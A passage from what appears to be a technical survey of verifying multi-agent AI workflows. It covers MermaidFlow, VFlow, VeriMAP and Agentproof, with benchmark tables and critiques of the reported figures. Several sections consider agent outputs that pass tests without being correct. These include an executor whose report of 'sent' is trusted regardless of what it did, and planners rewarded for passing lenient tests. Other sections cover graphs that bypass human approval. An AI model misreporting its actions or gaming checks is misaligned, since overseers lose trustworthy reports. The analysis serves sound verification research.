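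Despite the theorem, a checker can settle many individual programs, such as the email workflow, whose loop runs at most three times. A checker can also be conservative, accepting a workflow only if it can trace every route to `send` back to a reviewer's "yes". Such a checker never accepts a bad workflow, but it rejects some harmless ones, including `handle` when `any_program` runs forever. Adding a time limit changes the question from whether a program ever stops to whether it stops within three minutes, which a computer can settle by waiting. People can also restrict the language so that a workflow can only be a finite list of steps and arrows, all of which a program can examine.

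### Typed graphs in a diagram language

*MermaidFlow* (2025) restricts the language. Its workflows are flowcharts in Mermaid, a simple text format that software can turn into diagrams. Here is a small workflow for mathematics problems in this style:

```
flowchart TD
    PROBLEM([Problem])
    SOLVE1["Custom (role: solver)"]
    SOLVE2["Custom (role: second solver)"]
    PICK["ScEnsemble"]
    RETURN([Answer])

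    class PROBLEM,RETURN Interface
    class SOLVE1,SOLVE2 CustomOp
    class PICK ScEnsembleOp

    PROBLEM --> SOLVE1
    PROBLEM --> SOLVE2
    SOLVE1 --> PICK
    SOLVE2 --> PICK
    PICK --> RETURN
```

The `class` lines give each node a type. Interface nodes mark the start and end. Custom and ScEnsemble nodes work like AFlow's Custom and Ensemble operators, and mathematics workflows can also use AFlow's Programmer operator. Programming workflows have one node type for writing code and another for testing it. The optimiser model is not allowed to invent new types.

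In ordinary Mermaid, a `class` line only sets a node's colours, so Mermaid's own compiler can find a syntax error but knows nothing about these types. The researchers therefore wrote a separate checker with five rules:

1. The graph has a PROBLEM node and a RETURN node.
2. Every node is on a route from PROBLEM to RETURN.
3. PROBLEM and RETURN have the Interface type.
4. Every other node has a type from the permitted list.
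5. Every ScEnsemble node has at least two incoming edges.

The paper also defines an input and an output type for each node, and requires the types at the two ends of every edge to match. None of the five rules tests this. The optimiser model gets the connection rules in its prompt, but it may not follow them.

### Six ways to edit a graph

The search changes workflows with six kinds of edit, each with a condition that is meant to keep the graph valid.

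| Edit | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Give a node a new prompt or role | The node keeps its type |
| Addition | Put a new node on an existing edge | Types match on both sides |
| Rewiring | Move one end of an edge to another node | Types match along the new edge |
| Deletion | Remove a node from a chain and join its neighbours | The neighbours' types match |
| Subgraph mutation | Replace one part of the graph with another | Both parts have the same input and output types |
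| Crossover | Swap parts of two workflows at a node they share | Types still match where the parts join |

MermaidFlow states as a lemma that these edits always turn a valid graph into another valid graph. If so, every workflow in the search would be valid. But the search still needs the checker, because matching types don't guarantee a valid graph. In the graph above, redirecting the edge that leaves PROBLEM from `SOLVE1` to `SOLVE2` keeps the types matched but leaves `SOLVE1` without any input. A language model makes the edits by writing out a complete new graph, so it can also make mistakes that the six definitions don't allow.

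Suppose the model rewires the edge from `SOLVE1` to `PICK` so that it leads to `SOLVE2`, hoping that the second solver will improve on the first answer:

```
PROBLEM --> SOLVE1
PROBLEM --> SOLVE2
SOLVE1 --> SOLVE2
SOLVE2 --> PICK
PICK --> RETURN
```

Both solvers take text and return text, so the types match, and every node is still on a route from PROBLEM to RETURN. But `PICK` now has only one answer to choose from, which breaks the fifth rule. The checker rejects the graph, and the model gets the faulty version and the error message for its next attempt.

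Now suppose the model adds a Custom node called `REFINE` between `PICK` and RETURN, to tidy the chosen answer:

```
PICK --> REFINE
REFINE --> RETURN
```

The new graph satisfies all five rules. MermaidFlow's best workflow for the MATH benchmark ends with a step like this. The step's prompt refers to the problem and the solutions, but the step receives only the one solution that the ensemble picked. It may still work, since the solvers' prompts ask them to restate the problem, but the checker has no rule that compares a prompt with a node's inputs.

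### Judging before checking

In each round, MermaidFlow draws two parent workflows with a formula much like AFlow's. GPT-4o-mini then writes four new graphs, usually by editing one parent and about a tenth of the time by crossing the two. The same model scores each graph from 1 to 10 on coherence, innovation, balance of complexity, quality of prompts and the reason given for the change. Only the graph with the highest total runs on the validation problems. The paper doesn't test whether choosing graphs this way is better than choosing them at random.

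According to the paper's main text, the checker verifies all four graphs before the judge compares them. In the printed algorithm, however, the judge chooses first and the checker examines only the winner. If the winner fails, the model writes four more graphs. After a set number of attempts, the algorithm returns the last graph even if it failed. Skipping the round would be safer, because returning a failed graph lets an invalid workflow reach the next stage.

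### What "safety-constrained" means

The researchers call their method "safety-constrained" evolution, but by "safe" they mean that a graph is well-formed. The five rules don't test for harm. The workflow in which Shao and colleagues found weaker refusals would pass all five, and so would a graph with a Custom node prompted to produce malware.

The format would make it easy to add a behavioural rule. If MermaidFlow had node types for `approve` and `send`, a few more lines of code could reject any graph with a path that reaches `send` without passing through `approve`. The published system has no such rule and wouldn't need one for its benchmarks.

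### Results against AFlow and ADAS

The experiments use GPT-4o-mini both to design workflows and to run them. The scores are averages of three runs, in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 87.57 | 46.29 | 87.49 | 70.29 | 72.91 |
| ADAS | 88.35 | 43.18 | 84.19 | 77.05 | 73.19 |
| AFlow | 90.11 | 52.81 | 90.08 | 81.67 | 78.67 |
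| MaAS | 91.47 | 52.19 | 91.57 | 82.17 | 79.35 |
| MermaidFlow | 92.39 | 55.42 | 92.87 | 82.31 | 80.75 |

MermaidFlow leads AFlow by 2.08 points on average. The paper reports a 5.54-point lead over ADAS, but the lead calculated from the individual scores is 7.56 points. Some of the gaps are very small. On HumanEval, the lead over AFlow is about four problems out of 131, and on MBPP, the lead over MaAS is half a problem out of 341. The lead on MATH is larger, at about 13 problems out of 486.

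MermaidFlow and AFlow differed more in how often the search produced a workflow that could run. More than 90 percent of MermaidFlow's attempts produced valid Python, compared with about 50 percent of AFlow's, which over 20 rounds is roughly 18 usable candidates against 10. Yue and colleagues consider this a general reason to constrain the search, since searching among mostly invalid workflows quickly gets too expensive.

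AFlow's low figure may be partly due to its optimiser model. When AFlow used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimiser, only three candidates in its MATH search scored zero. The MermaidFlow comparison used the weaker GPT-4o-mini for both systems, which is fair but favours whichever system requires less coding skill from its optimiser.

The paper has two further experiments. One compares the learning curves of MermaidFlow and AFlow on MATH, where MermaidFlow improved more steadily. The other replaces the model that designs the workflows:

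| Model designing the workflows | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.87 | 92.39 |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.13 | 93.83 |
| GPT-4o | 94.66 | 93.94 |

Neither experiment removes the checker, the judge or crossover, so MermaidFlow's lead could come from the graph language, choosing among four candidates, retrying after errors or better prompts. Running the same search with the checker switched off would show how much its rules contribute.

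*MermaidFlow-CF* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looks at constraints more directly. It sorts them into four types, which cover resource limits, whether the workflow can run, whether its structure is valid and whether its steps make causal sense. It reports fewer violations than AFlow and markedly fewer failures that spread from one step to the next. The researchers credit the graph language, but the two systems also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

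### Translating the graph into Python

The checker examines the graph, but the computer runs Python, which GPT-4o-mini writes from the graph. The researchers consider this translation reliable because Mermaid is so regular. The algorithm includes no step that compares the two versions, and they differ in the best workflow for HumanEval:

```
graph:   PICK --> TEST --pass--> RETURN
                   |
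                   +--fail--> FIX --> RETURN

Python:  PICK --> TEST --pass--> return the program
                   |
                   +--fail--> FIX --> TEST --pass--> return the fix

|

+--fail--> return the first program
```

The second test in the Python version is probably an improvement, but the change to `FIX`'s input makes the workflow worse. `FIX` gets its input from `TEST` in the graph, but the Python code gives it only the original problem. Its prompt is to improve the previous solution, so the model has to repair a program that isn't in its input. The translation also turned `FIX` from a code-writing node into a general Custom node.

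These differences did little harm on a programming benchmark. In the email workflow, a translator that drops or adds a connection could let a reply go out without approval, even though the graph passed every check. The figure of more than 90 percent doesn't measure this risk, because it counts code that runs, whether or not the code matches its graph.

An ordinary program could do the translation instead of a language model, because each node type corresponds to one ready-made operator. The program would turn every node into a function call and every edge into an argument. Programmers would need to get it right only once, whereas a language model could make a mistake on each new workflow.

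### VFlow: hardware tools inside the search

A valid graph can still produce wrong answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VFlow*, work on a task where software can check the answers well: writing circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They extended AFlow's search with operators that check syntax, simulate the circuit and analyse the result. The checks come in three levels, with the cheapest first:

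1. The syntax and some fixed rules must pass, or the design scores zero.
2. A simulator runs the circuit on test inputs and measures the share of correct outputs.
3. The circuit must give the right output on every one of a set of unusual cases.

A synthesis tool also tries to turn the code into logic gates, which isn't possible for all valid Verilog. VFlow uses its measurements to penalise designs that are too slow, too large or too power-hungry:

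$$G = G_{\text{functional}} - \sum_i \lambda_i \max(0,\, G_i - C_i)$$

Here *G*ᵢ is a measurement such as area, *C*ᵢ is its limit, and λᵢ sets the size of the penalty. Exceeding a limit lowers a design's score but doesn't disqualify it, so a design that passes every test but is too large will beat a smaller one that passes 90 percent of them, unless the penalty exceeds 0.1.

On VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 problems, VFlow's first answers were correct 83.6 percent of the time. PromptV, a team of agents with a fixed design, scored 77.5 percent, and a single model call scored 46.7 percent. The checks seem to have contributed a lot. Without syntax validation, the score fell by 12.3 points on machine-written problem descriptions and 7.4 points on human-written ones. In the search log, the largest gain came in round 6, when the workflow started using comprehensive test cases and its score rose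 from 0.71 to 0.81.

All of these checks examine the circuit rather than the workflow's graph. They help the search choose a good workflow, and they can catch a faulty design each time the workflow runs. The evidence is also limited to the cases the simulator tries. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

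An example in the VFlow paper shows how code can pass a test without matching its description. The caption describes a counter with a synchronous reset, which returns to zero only on a clock tick, but the code below it uses an asynchronous reset, which takes effect at once. Both versions give the same output if a test holds the reset signal through a tick and reads the counter just after each tick. A short reset pulse between ticks would clear only the asynchronous counter. A syntax check would not catch the mismatch either, because both kinds of reset are valid Verilog.

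### How the text format affects validity

SEW compares workflow languages more directly. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite workflows for programming problems in five text formats, then measured how many of the new workflows were valid and how many produced executable Python. The formats included BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, and CoRE, a mixture of plain language and flowchart in which each line specifies the next step.

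| Format | Valid workflows | Produced executable code |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN | 91.5% | 58.0% |
| Python | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| YAML | 83.5% | 60.5% |
| CoRE | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Pseudo-code | 60.0% | 45.0% |

Pseudo-code, the least formal of the five, did worst on both measures. But Python was as good as BPMN on validity, so a diagram language isn't automatically better. These results are for Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini used in the MermaidFlow experiments. A capable model may rarely write the broken Python that a restricted language prevents.

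Liu and colleagues recommend CoRE because it has the highest share in the last column. They say this share can't exceed the share of valid workflows, since an invalid workflow can't complete the task. But CoRE's share in the last column is two points higher than its share of valid workflows, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else. A small counting error would still leave CoRE well ahead of YAML, but the ranking needs a second measurement.

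For the other four formats, between a quarter and a half of the valid workflows failed to produce executable code. Some of the printed workflows suggest that a workflow can be valid in format but poorly designed. In one, a reviewing agent may return only a 1 or a 0, but the next agent's prompt is written as if it will receive comments and reasons. In another, evolution changed the prompt of an agent that should summarise programming tasks, and the new prompt begins as a science-fiction writing exercise about a floating city above a dying Earth.

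### What a restricted language gives up

MermaidFlow's graphs exclude cycles, although none of the five rules checks for them. The email workflow loops from `approve` back to `draft`, so in MermaidFlow it would need three copies of both steps, one for each permitted attempt. This is clumsy but possible because the number of attempts is fixed. A loop over a customer's attachments is harder to replace because the number of attachments varies between emails. Python can handle this with a single `for` statement, but MermaidFlow would need a new node type that repeats a step for every item.

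A program can find every node that a graph's edges can reach whether or not the graph has cycles, so checking routes doesn't require banning loops. Loops mainly make it harder to show that a workflow stops, and a limit on the number of rounds solves that. A language with loops, round limits and a "for each" node would cover more tasks and still let a checker list every step.

On the four benchmarks, the restrictions don't seem to have reduced accuracy much. MermaidFlow's best workflows generate several answers, pick one and sometimes test or refine it, and AFlow found similar patterns in unrestricted Python. But the benchmark problems are short, and an office task with exceptions, waiting times and a varying number of documents would be a harder test of the language.

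Restricting the graph also doesn't restrict the code inside a node. MermaidFlow's best workflow for GSM8K has six Programmer nodes, each of which writes and runs its own Python. The checker can confirm that these nodes are connected, but their code doesn't exist until the workflow runs, and Rice's theorem applies to it as to any other program. If one of those nodes could reach the company's mail server, it could send an email even if the graph had no `send` step. A check of the graph is therefore reliable only if the sandbox also stops each node's code from doing things the graph doesn't show.

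## VeriMAP: a planner that writes a check for every step

A graph check can't test a step's output, because the output doesn't exist yet. But a model that plans a workflow can specify in advance what a good output must look like. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriMAP, in which a planner model splits a task into steps and writes tests, called verification functions, for each one. Some are Python code, and the rest are plain-language criteria that another model applies.

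The planner writes the tests before the run, but they check each step's output, so they can catch a fault only after the step has run. Nothing tests the plan itself. If the planner left the approval step out of the email workflow, every remaining step could pass its tests and the email would go out without approval.

### One problem, from plan to answer

The paper follows VeriMAP through an olympiad problem about this equation:

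$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The task is to find a real number *x*₀ that is not a solution for any real *a*. Solving for *a* gives

$$a = -\frac{x^4+x^3-2x^2}{x^4-3x^2-4}$$

The only correct answer is 2. The denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, but putting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every *a*. Putting in 2 gives 16 = 0, which no *a* can satisfy.

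The planner, GPT-4.1, divides the problem into three steps: derive the formula for *a*, find the values that make it undefined, and check those values before answering. In the planner's format, the last step might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "S3",
  "name": "Check the candidates and answer",
  "instruction": "Keep each candidate that is never a solution ...",
  "input": ["S1.formula", "S2.candidates"],
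  "output": ["answer"],
  "verification": [
    {"name": "test_answer_type", "type": "python", "code": "..."},
    {"name": "test_never_a_solution", "type": "python", "code": "..."}
  ]
}
```

The `input` line names outputs of earlier steps. Every variable has its own name across the whole plan, so a later step can refer to it without ambiguity. Here is a simplified version of the test that the paper prints:

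```python
a = sympy.Symbol("a")
for x0 in outputs["answer"]:
    value = sympy.simplify((1 + a)*x0**4 + x0**3 - (3*a + 2)*x0**2 - 4*a)
    assert a not in value.free_symbols   # otherwise some a makes x0 a solution
    assert value != 0                    # otherwise x0 is always a solution
```

A cheaper executor model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out each step. It receives the step's instruction and inputs but not the original task, and it can use tools such as a Python interpreter for up to 20 rounds. In the example, it copied −2 and 2 from the previous step. The test failed on −2, so the executor tried again with the error message and returned only 2.

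The test caught the mistake because the planner wrote it from the original equation, while the executor had relied on the formula. A comparison system whose verifier had no such test accepted both values, since both make the denominator zero. The printed test would still accept an empty list of answers, because its loop would have nothing to check, so another test would have to require at least one answer.

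### Three tries and five plans

An ordinary program, the coordinator, runs the steps one at a time:

```
for up to 5 plans:
    for each step, in order:
        for up to 3 tries:
            run the step, then its tests
            if every test passes, go to the next step
        if no try passed, write a new plan and start again
    return the final output
report failure
```

When the planner writes a new plan, its prompt includes the failed plan, along with a record of the failed step and the steps that led to it. Execution then restarts from the beginning of the new plan.

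Restarting is harmless for a mathematics problem, but it can do harm when a step affects the outside world. Suppose the email workflow has a faulty test on `send` that always fails. Each try would send the customer another email, and with three tries under each of five plans, the customer could receive 15. *Kaer* (2026), a later planning system, keeps completed steps and their outputs when it replans, so it doesn't repeat work that succeeded. Keeping completed steps would not prevent the duplicate emails here, because the coordinator would class `send` as failed even though the email had gone out, so the mail tool itself would have to block them.

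The tests also examine what an executor reports, which may differ from what it did. A Python test that looks for `"status": "sent"` in the output passes whether or not the executor sent the email. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes tests for whole tasks, compares the database before and after the task. When that comparison can show whether a requirement was met, it overrides anything the agent wrote.

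### Results on five benchmarks

The baselines include single ReAct agents. MAP uses the same planner and executor as VeriMAP but has no checks. MAP-V adds a model that judges each output against the step's instruction. Scores are in percent.

| Method | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini agent | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
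| One GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| MAP | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| MAP-V | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| MAP-V, one pass | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

MultiHopRAG asks questions that need facts from several news articles, BigCodeBench-Hard has programming tasks that use many software libraries, and Olympiads has competition mathematics.

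VeriMAP has the highest score in every column, but some of its leads over the single GPT-4.1 agent are small. It leads by three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and by two problems out of 500 on Olympiads. The 9.8-point gain on Olympiads in the paper's introduction comes from a separate experiment with o3 as the planner. With GPT-4.1, the 9.8-point gain is on MultiHopRAG.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described all results as averages of three runs in the October 2025 version of their paper, but dropped that sentence from the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026. Every BigCodeBench-Hard score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 74. Averages of three runs would rarely produce this pattern, so these scores may come from single runs.

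Planning without checks sharply lowered accuracy on easy problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 90 percent of GSM8K by itself, but only 57.2 percent when it carried out the steps of a MAP plan. Much of VeriMAP's gain over MAP on GSM8K therefore comes from recovering accuracy that was lost by splitting the task. VeriMAP also differs from both MAP systems in using named, structured inputs and outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

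The one-pass rows are meant to show what replanning adds. Without replanning, VeriMAP solves seven fewer tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and scores 9.2 points lower on Olympiads, well below the single GPT-4.1 agent. According to the paper's appendix, these runs also had no retries, and a failed output went on to the next step. If so, the drop reflects the loss of both retries and replanning, and the checks could not have changed any answer in a one-pass run. Yet MAP-V scored 82.0 percent on GSM8K in one pass and MAP scored 57.2 percent, although they differ mainly in a check that should have had no effect. Either the one-pass runs allowed some retries or the two systems differ in some other way.

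With its extra checks and retries, VeriMAP costs roughly a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it used an average of 1.85 plans per task, compared with 1.07 for MAP-V. The table doesn't include a baseline in which one agent makes several independent attempts for a similar total cost.

### Stronger planners and weaker results

VeriMAP's results were less consistently good with other planners. In these experiments, it still used GPT-4o-mini as the executor, while each single agent used the stronger model for everything.

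| Model | System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | One agent | 31.8 | 95.5 | 39.2 | 95.6 | 58.6 |
| o3 | VeriMAP | 55.8 | 89.0 | 40.5 | 95.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One agent | 84.4 | 95.7 | 27.8 | 61.4 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | VeriMAP | 64.6 | 87.6 | 32.4 | 95.6 | 47.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One agent | 59.8 | 93.3 | 37.8 | 95.8 | 64.4 |
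| gpt-oss-120b | VeriMAP | 71.6 | 94.1 | 41.9 | 95.4 | 68.8 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriMAP scored almost 20 points lower than the single agent on MultiHopRAG and 8 points lower on HumanEval, probably because Claude could search and program better than the small model that received its instructions. MAP-V also beat VeriMAP on MultiHopRAG, by 10 points with o3 as the planner and by 14.4 with Claude.

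VeriMAP's largest gain in the table is weak evidence for the method. Xu and colleagues traced the single Claude agent's poor GSM8K result to prompts and format rules that they had tuned for GPT-4.1, and a similar problem may have affected the agent's Olympiads score. VeriMAP's Olympiads gains of 9.8 points with o3 and 4.4 points with gpt-oss-120b are more convincing.

### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

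Xu and colleagues also measured how often the checks were wrong. A false pass is a wrong answer that the checks accept, and a false alarm is a correct answer that they reject. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | VeriMAP false passes | VeriMAP false alarms | MAP-V false passes | MAP-V false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| HumanEval | 2.1 | 18.6 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
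| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0 | 21.6 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Olympiads | 55.4 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 1.4 |

The paper doesn't define the percentages, but they seem to be shares of all tasks. VeriMAP's rate of false passes on GSM8K equals its rate of wrong answers, 6.4 percent, and MAP-V's two rates also match on BigCodeBench-Hard. On HumanEval, however, MAP-V has more false passes than wrong answers. The false passes may have been counted on a different run or a slightly different set of tasks.

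On this reading, 277 of VeriMAP's 294 wrong answers on Olympiads passed every test. Of the answers that passed, 42 percent were correct, compared with 41.2 percent of all answers, so passing was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The tests may have caught other mistakes earlier, which the executor then repaired. On GSM8K, every remaining wrong answer passed.

VeriMAP's tests were more useful on programming tasks, where a test can run the program and inspect the result. On BigCodeBench-Hard, MAP-V's checks accepted every wrong program, while VeriMAP's tests accepted 17 of 44 wrong programs. The tests were less useful on MultiHopRAG, where the planner wrote almost only plain-language criteria. GPT-4o-mini both produced and judged the answers, and VeriMAP accepted slightly more wrong answers than MAP-V.

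The false alarms complicate the accuracy scores. On HumanEval, 93.9 percent of answers were correct and 18.6 percent were correct but rejected. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the accuracy score appears to include answers that VeriMAP rejected. But in the coordinator's pseudocode, VeriMAP reports failure if no plan passes. If VeriMAP ran that way and withheld rejected answers, it would return correct programs for only about 75 percent of HumanEval tasks, compared with 90 percent for the single GPT-4.1 agent. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it would return 14 correct programs instead of 30.

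### Requiring every test to pass

A VeriMAP step fails if any one of its tests fails. Suppose a step has ten tests, and each one wrongly rejects a correct output 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rejects it is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

so the step rejects 18 percent of correct outputs. This isn't an extreme case, since the planner's tests ran about 17 times per task on BigCodeBench-Hard, although that total covers all the steps.

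Whether retries help depends on why a test fails. If a model judges the output and sometimes errs at random, three independent tries would reduce the 18 percent to 0.6 percent. If the error is in a Python test, the same correct output fails every time. The executor may then follow the error message and change a correct answer into a wrong one that passes.

A looser rule could let a step pass with one failed test. In the example above, that would reduce false alarms from 18 to 1.6 percent. But it would also let a step with a serious fault pass if only one test caught the fault, as with the test that rejected −2. Xu and colleagues suggest giving tests different weights and leave this to future work.

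Zhang, Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with a much newer model, GLM-5.2. Their system writes its tests before any attempt at the task, and the tests mainly err by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, adding nine short rules about writing tests raised agreement with the official verdicts from 0.25 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One rule is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Without the rules, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

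### Tests that repeat the planner's mistake

Adding tests catches more mistakes only if the tests miss them for different reasons. If ten tests each had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a given mistake, together they would catch it 97 percent of the time. VeriMAP's tests ran about 16 times per task on Olympiads and still missed most wrong answers.

One reason a wrong result can pass VeriMAP's tests is that the same model writes the instructions and the tests from the same reading of the task. Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my second order if the first has shipped." The planner misreads this, tells the executor to cancel both orders, and writes a test that both are cancelled. The executor cancels both, and the test passes. The executor can't detect the mistake because it never sees the customer's email. VeriMAP is better suited to cases where the planner understands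 the request but the executor does not.

Writing a test may also be as hard as solving the problem. In the olympiad example, a proposed answer was easy to test by substituting it into the equation. For a problem that asks how many arrangements satisfy some condition, the planner may be able to test only that the answer is a positive whole number, unless it can count the arrangements another way.

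*interwhen* (2026) separates two ways a generated test can be wrong. The formal rule may misstate the policy, or the code may not match the rule. In that study, a person compared each of 20 generated rules with the sentence it came from and found no mismatches. This check was practical because the policy stayed the same for every customer. VeriMAP's tests are new for each task, so a person would have to read them while the task waited.

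Labelled examples can also expose bad tests. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had models write Python tests for answers from GPT-4.1, then improved the tests with a search much like AFlow's. In each round, a model reads examples of false passes and false alarms and edits the tests. On competition mathematics, the search raised the F1 score of tests written by GPT-5.4 from 38.8 to 80.1. F1 combines how many of the right cases a test finds with how often its verdicts are correct.

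Three of the five models in that study began at exactly 38.8, and their first drafts may have rejected every answer. GPT-4.1 had solved 36.7 percent of the problems, so a test that rejected everything would score 38.8 if F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers. The final scores are somewhat inflated, because the search chose the tests using the same labelled answers they were scored on. On answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4's mathematics tests still improved from 50.1 to 74.8, but its function-call tests stayed at 49.7.

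*SBCO* (2026) uses labels more simply. It scores each generated test on a small set of known passes and failures, and keeps very poor tests out of its collection. The email company could do the same for checks that apply to every reply, such as whether the reply quotes the right order number, but not for a test the planner has just written for one unusual email.

Training the planner on its own tests carries a further risk, because it rewards plans that pass due to lenient tests as well as plans that pass due to good steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to prefer plans that had passed verification over plans that had failed. Accuracy rose from 41.2 to 44.9 percent on Olympiads but fell from 78.2 to 64.8 percent on MultiHopRAG.

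### Comparing VeriMAP with AFlow

VeriMAP and AFlow score almost the same on the two benchmarks they share. AFlow reached 94.7 percent on HumanEval and 93.5 percent on GSM8K, and VeriMAP reached 93.9 and 93.6 percent, both with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. But the figures come from separate experiments, and no published study seems to have run both systems on the same problems.

The test sets differ. Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on the four-fifths of each benchmark that its search had not used, while the VeriMAP paper lists all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 500 from GSM8K. The basic set-ups also differ. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 87.0 percent on HumanEval in the AFlow experiments and 81.1 percent in VeriMAP's, where it worked as an agent with tools. That gap is far larger than the gap between AFlow's and VeriMAP's scores.

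AFlow's search is a one-time cost before deployment. VeriMAP has no search, but it uses GPT-4.1 to write a plan for every problem and may have it write four more, so its cost per problem doesn't fall with use.

AFlow's test score comes from labelled examples before deployment, and it can't show whether a particular reply is wrong. VeriMAP needs no labelled examples and passes or fails each output during the run, but nobody has measured how accurate its tests are. Xu and colleagues specify that the planner has no access to the benchmark's own unit tests, so it has to write its tests from the task description alone.

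A company with a few hundred scored emails could measure a template on them, as AFlow does, and also run a few well-tested checks on every reply. When a request is unlike anything in the company's records, VeriMAP's tests may be the only check available on the content of the reply. Those tests are more useful if code can look up facts in the reply than if they depend on another model's opinion.

### Later planners that check the plan too

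Several systems from 2026 add a check before the first step runs. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a model proposes subtasks, and ordinary software accepts them only if they cover the task and contain no cycle. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) validates the plan's graph because a malformed plan would otherwise fail only after part of it had run. A model then judges each output and decides whether to continue, retry or change the plan.

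*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a method that commits to a plan only if every precondition is an established fact or follows from established facts. In the email workflow, it would have to confirm that an order exists before committing to a plan to refund it. VeriMAP could run the refund step first and discover that the order doesn't exist only when a test failed.

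*Soteria* (2026) verifies the plan before the run, monitors the run itself, and measures what each part adds. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans succeeded 44 percent of the time and broke the rules 13 times. Verifying the plans first raised success to 46 percent and cut violations to 10. Dividing them into smaller plans raised success to 50 percent. Adding the monitor raised it to 60 percent and removed all the violations, so most of the safety improvement on these tasks came from checks during the run.

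## Agentproof: checking the workflow graph before deployment

MermaidFlow's rules apply only to workflows in its own format. Most companies build theirs with a general toolkit, and each toolkit stores the steps differently. *Agentproof*, a tool from March 2026, reads workflows from four toolkits and converts them all into the same kind of graph. It then uses standard graph algorithms to search for faults without running the workflow.

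### One graph from four toolkits

In LangGraph, developers add each node and edge by name, so Agentproof can copy the graph almost directly. The other three need more interpretation:

- CrewAI takes a list of tasks and a setting for whether they run in order or under a manager. Agentproof makes each task a node and works out the edges from the setting and from which tasks use each other's results.
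- AutoGen puts agents in a group chat. If they take turns, the speaking order gives the edges, and the last speaker leads back to the first.
- Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops. Agentproof flattens the nesting into one graph.

Every node then gets one of eight types, including tool, model, human and router (a step that chooses between branches). Each edge also gets a type: direct, conditional, parallel or loop. Tool nodes list the tools they may call.

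General-purpose checkers such as SPIN can handle more kinds of rules than Agentproof, but someone must first describe the workflow in the checker's own language. That description takes about 60 lines for one email workflow with 8 nodes, while Agentproof builds its graph with a single function call.

Every later result depends on this conversion. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof currently identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would therefore treat the email workflow's `approve` node as a model call and report that no person is involved. The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a model step named `humanise_reply` would be classed as a human step. The researchers plan to use LangGraph's own markers for where a run pauses instead.

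### Six checks in linear time

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | Every edge leaving a router is conditional |
| Human step | The graph contains at least one human node |
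| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools |

The first check uses breadth-first search. The program starts a list with the entry node, then takes nodes off in order and adds any unseen nodes they lead to. Each node joins the list once, and the program looks at each edge once. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges, which is what "linear time" means here. The second check also runs the search backwards from the exits. The other four need only one pass over the nodes or edges.

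Following every path separately would take far longer. For example, a workflow that splits in two and rejoins 20 times in a row has 61 nodes and 80 edges but more than a million paths.

When a check fails, Agentproof usually returns a witness path, a route through the graph that shows the fault. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The witness path goes from the start through `classify`, `router` and `normal_handler` to `draft_response`, where the run stops. A test would find this fault only if it included a normal-priority email.

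By default, Agentproof's human-step test only checks whether the graph contains a human node, so the email workflow with the forgotten edge from `draft` to `send` would pass. An optional stronger version deletes all the human nodes and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches `send`, there is a path to it that bypasses every human node.

### Soundness in business workflows

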